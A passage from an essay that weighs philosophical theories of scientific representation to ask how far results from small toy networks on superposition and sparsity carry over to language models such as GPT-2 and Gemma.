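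Zamora Bonilla, in *Models, representation, and idealization* (2025), finds the radical project hard to understand. Scientists constantly describe their models as models of something, and the radical view treats this as misleading. He compares the project to explaining what musicians and instrument makers do without any musical vocabulary, and treating the musicians' own use of that vocabulary as a mistake. It seems to him just as obvious that Crick and Watson's model represented DNA as that people use pianos to play music. He argues that if a philosophical theory of representation has absurd consequences, we should give up the theory rather than the ordinary word "representation".

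The comparison is a fair reply to the suggestion that scientists are confused when they talk this way. It doesn't show that representation explains anything, and Zamora Bonilla doesn't claim that it does. In his view, a model represents its target only in that people use it to draw conclusions about the target. He even says that "we just do not learn (about the world) from models". We learn which models work by testing the target. A student can learn chemistry from the periodic table only because generations of chemists have already checked it against the elements.

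Following Hughes, Zamora Bonilla divides the use of a model into a step from the target to the model, a derivation inside the model, and a step back to the target. He argues that the whole cycle needs justifying, including the measurements with which scientists enter the model, and not only the step back that some philosophers ask about. A weather forecaster starts by feeding in today's temperatures and pressures. Nobody fed GPT-2's features into the 2022 network, because nobody has a list of them. Prieto and colleagues came closer, since they took their correlations from real text, and so did Liu, Liu and Gore, who could at least count a language model's tokens and dimensions. In the other cases, researchers chose the inputs themselves and then tried to step back to a target without having started from measurements of it.

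### Four conditions and a key

Roman Frigg and James Nguyen offer a theory for philosophers who want representation to explain more. *Scientific Representation* (2022) introduces the problem with a shipbuilder who tows a scale model through a tank and measures the resistance it meets. The shipbuilder wants to know how powerful the real ship's engine must be, so somebody has to translate the measurement into a claim about the ship. Frigg and Nguyen separate what makes a model a representation from what makes it an accurate one. If a shipbuilder who had never seen the ship used an empty barrel as the model, the barrel would still represent the ship, but inaccurately.

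The theory is known as DEKI, after its four conditions. In the version that Sartori defends, a model represents a target when:

- the model denotes the target, as a name denotes its bearer;
- the model exemplifies certain properties, meaning that it has them and also draws attention to them (a swatch in a curtain shop exemplifies its colour, but not the country it came from);
- a key converts these properties into others;
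- people impute the converted properties to the target.

The representation is accurate if the target has the imputed properties. The model need not resemble the target, because the key can be almost any rule of translation. The key for litmus paper, for example, translates a colour into a level of acidity, and the two are not alike in any useful sense.

Another of Nguyen and Frigg's examples shows how a false model can lead to a true claim. A stunt planner wants a car to jump across a half-open drawbridge and models the car as a sphere in a vacuum. For a bridge 60 metres long with its leaves raised to 30 degrees, their formula gives a minimum speed of about 9.5 metres per second. Air resistance slows a real car, so a sensible key would translate this result into the claim that the car must go faster than the sphere.

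Sartori uses the theory to reply to Knuuttila about her favourite example, Tobin's ultra-Keynesian economy. Knuuttila finds it hard to say which real system Tobin's model is supposed to represent. An anonymous reviewer of Sartori's paper objected that Tobin's model can compete with Friedman's only if both are about the same thing. Sartori grants Knuuttila that Tobin wasn't trying to describe the actual mechanism, but argues that the mechanism is supposed to be possible in economies like ours. With a key that turns "this happens in the model" into "this could happen in a real economy", Tobin's model represents real economies. Sartori concludes that the reviewer was right, because the two models share a target and make different claims about what is possible for it.

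Whether Tobin's model must denote the American economy to compete with Friedman's account depends on what "competing" means. The model can be a counterexample to Friedman's inference without denoting that economy. But a monetarist could dismiss it if it had nothing to do with economies of the kind Friedman studied. The counterexample weakens the inference only if the possibility it describes might actually hold in the system in dispute, and Sartori seems right to that extent. The same applies to the incidental network when someone uses it against a claim about GPT-2.

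### A key for the effect of sparsity

Sartori compares his treatment of Tobin with Nguyen's proposal for highly idealised toy models. Nguyen translates what happens in the toy into a claim about what the target is susceptible to. A key of this kind for the 2022 sparsity result might look like this.

| In the 2022 network | In one layer of a language model |
|---|---|
| Input coordinate | A property of the text that later layers use |
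| Hidden dimensions (m) | The width of the layer |
| Density (p) | The share of positions in the text where the property is present |
| Importance | How much worse the model's predictions become if someone erases the property from the layer |
| ReLU in the read-out | Any later step that can suppress weak signals |
| Rarer features share dimensions more | The layer is susceptible to packing properties more tightly, the rarer they are |
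| Pentagons, antiprisms, exact thresholds | No translation |

The word "susceptible" makes the claim much easier to defend, because the circle of months is then not a counterexample. A wine glass wrapped in foam is still fragile. Similarly, a layer could be susceptible to packing rare properties tightly even if something else, such as strong correlations or a penalty on large weights, determines how it actually arranges them.

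However, a claim this safe may be hard to test. If a layer does not pack its rare properties, a defender can always say that some other pressure prevented it. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the rarity and leave the other pressures alone. They could train two small language models on the same text, after removing nine-tenths of the passages on certain subjects from one model's copy. If the susceptibility claim is right, the directions for those subjects should overlap more with other directions in the model trained on fewer of those passages, or vanish, as the rare feature in the 2022 pentagon eventually did. The researchers would also have to train both models long enough to avoid the false signs of sharing in Bal's first sweep.

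Users of sparse autoencoders assume that language models do store features in superposition, so they need more than evidence that the models could do so.

### What the key adds

Sartori distinguishes two ways a conclusion drawn from a model can be correct. It is internally correct if we have read the model properly. The key and the assumptions built into the model determine whether we have. It is externally correct if it is true of the target. He accepts that the justification for external correctness always comes at least partly from outside the model, from much the same sources that Knuuttila lists.

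If so, what does the key add? We could have asserted directly that language models tend to pack rare features tightly, and then looked for evidence. Writing that assertion in the bottom half of a table doesn't make it more probable.

The keys in the standard examples are different because people already had reasons to trust them. Chemists can calibrate litmus paper on solutions of known acidity. Shipbuilders can use fluid mechanics to work out how resistance changes with size. The stunt planner knows that air slows cars down. These reasons come from outside the model, and they make the key more than a guess, so people can use it on new cases. Calibrating the key for the 2022 network would take a language model whose features and densities we already know. Nobody has done this, so each row is still a hypothesis.

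The key answers part of the objection, the part about which results to carry over. Sartori's definition requires a proper key, and he ties the key to the model's building assumptions. This counts against trying to rescue the pentagons with a key that turns "pentagon" into "cluster", even though such a key would make the 2022 geometry accurate. The pentagon arises because the features are independent and interchangeable, so a proper key should not apply it to months or other properties that go together. Working this out requires no data from a language model, only the fact that words in ordinary text are correlated.

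A key also shows which measurements are missing. Guo and colleagues estimate that a network needs a width of E log(n/E) to store n features with E active at once. Suppose that a layer of Gemma, with 2,304 dimensions, has 100,000 features to store. The formula gives a width of about 380 if 50 are active at once, about 1,240 if 200 are, and about 2,650, which is more than the layer has, if 500 are. So the same toy result, with the same key, implies either that Gemma has room for every feature or that it must leave some out, depending on how many are active at once, which nobody knows. The total number of features matters less, since with 200 active, a million features would raise the width only to about 1,700. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula gives no more than an order of magnitude and assumes independent features. But they suggest that anyone who wants to apply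 the toy to Gemma should first try to find out how many features are active at a time.

The key does not determine how strongly to believe the result. Shi and colleagues come closer to answering this with a six-level scale for claims about a feature, which runs from its presence in the hidden activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. The overlaps in the output heads are evidence about how language models store tokens, but the claim that those overlaps cause the loss is much higher on the scale than the evidence supports.

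Deep learning theorists practice a version of the same discipline. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph comparing many mathematical theories of neural networks, Zhao (2026) records the object each theory controls, the assumptions it requires, and the phenomena it leaves out. A good key for a toy network would need all of this information. Zhao does this without a theory of representation, which suggests that the useful part of the key is the habit of recording such information.

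One kind of use falls outside the four conditions. Biologists sometimes practise a technique on one organism before applying it to another, and Sartori agrees that the first organism doesn't represent the second in such cases. He compares this to practising with a hammer on tables before working on chairs. The autoencoder tests are like this, as far as they teach people how to handle autoencoders. But Sartori adds that the more theory a technique relies on, the more its transfer depends on the two systems matching in the relevant respects. A sparse autoencoder relies on a lot of theory, since it assumes that features are directions, that they add up, and that few are active at once. If Gemma's features break these assumptions, skill gained on toys may not help much. Even someone who refuses to call the toy a representation therefore needs something like a key.

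### Answers to what-if questions

In *External representations and scientific understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015) try to explain how manipulating a model of a system can give people new empirical understanding. They combine two ideas: that representing something means licensing inferences about it, and that explaining something means saying how it would have been different under other conditions. They also treat modelling as extended cognition, in which part of the thinking happens in the equations or the program instead of in the modeller's head. On their account, a model with false assumptions can still provide a true explanation, and we can judge its explanatory power by the contrasts it addresses.

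This helps us choose among results because it directs attention to a particular contrast. Suppose we ask why a neuron in a real network responds to both dogs and airplanes rather than to dogs alone. One possible answer, based on the 2022 network, is a shortage of neurons. Another, based on the incidental network, is chance at the start of training. These rival answers predict different effects of adding neurons. The exact angles of a pentagon don't answer any question that people had asked about language models, which is another reason not to apply them to real models.

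However, the explanation is true only if the language model responds to extra width as the answer describes. A toy network can license a false inference. Like the key, the inferential account clarifies what we would be claiming, but we still have to find out whether the claim is true.

### Toy networks as specimens

All of these replies treat the toy network as a stand-in for something else. A more direct argument is that toy networks and language models are both trained neural networks. Researchers who study a few mice to learn about mice don't usually worry about whether a mouse represents its species. If toy networks are specimens too, the gap described in the objection may be no wider than the gap between any sample and its population.

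Mary Morgan argued in a 2005 comparison of experiments and models in economics that experiments support stronger inferences about the world, because an experiment on people uses the same stuff as the economy it is about and a mathematical model doesn't. She added that a model can surprise its users, but an experiment can confound them by producing a result that their existing theory cannot explain. Emily Parke replied in a 2014 paper on experiments and computer simulations that neither advantage belongs to experiments in general, because whether a study gives good grounds for a conclusion depends on the details of the case, not on whether it is called an experiment or a simulation.

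Toy networks seem to support Parke's view because they are hard to classify. They are small programs run on random numbers, like a simulation, but they are also real instances of the thing under study, like the subjects of an experiment. Calling the 2022 work an experiment wouldn't make the pentagons it found more likely to appear in GPT-2.

Toy and real networks both combine weights with some nonlinear step and learn by reducing a loss. Whatever follows from these facts alone holds for both, such as the limit on how many features can have directions at right angles. This shared material also makes it easy to show that something is possible, as it did with the repressilator. Toy networks are also an exception to Zamora Bonilla's rule that we don't learn about the world from models, because a trained network is already part of the world that interpretability researchers study.

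But the results that interest people most also depend on things that toy and real networks don't share, such as the statistics of the data, the task and the number of layers. Similar components are therefore not enough to infer how a real network behaves from studying a toy one.

*A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* (Martín-Villuendas, 2026) contrasts two ways biologists use animals in research. Fruit flies are model organisms, which biologists study in the hope that the results will hold for many other species. Extrapolation is more reliable between closely related species, so biologists extend the results first to other species of the same genus, then to other genera, and then to more distant groups. The physiologist August Krogh, by contrast, worked on frogs because their unusually permeable skin made gas exchange easy to study. He didn't assume that other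 vertebrates were the same, and biologists determined case by case how widely his results applied.

The 2022 network has more in common with Krogh's frog than with a fruit fly, although one recent paper calls it a model organism. Its designers chose it because it makes a hard question easy to study, with features that anyone can read off the input. Biologists have some grounds for expecting a basic mechanism to be the same in flies and people, because both inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. That reason doesn't apply to the 20-input network and GPT-2, which have no common ancestor and share only what their designers put into both.

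Martín-Villuendas also repeats other biologists' warning that popular model organisms can become "comfort zones" that discourage awkward questions. Something similar may have happened with superposition. Prieto and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied it with sparse, uncorrelated features, although Elhage and colleagues had already tried correlated features in 2022 and seen the geometry change.

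Researchers who work on neural networks can list everything that a toy and a language model share by reading the code, and they can build the intermediate cases, which biologists usually cannot. One such case is the word network, in which the packing persisted when the features were correlated. A natural next step would be to use the same words but train the network to predict which words come next instead of recovering the ones it was given. If it still packed rare words more tightly than common ones, the difference in task, one of the largest between the toy and a language model, would matter less than it now seems to.
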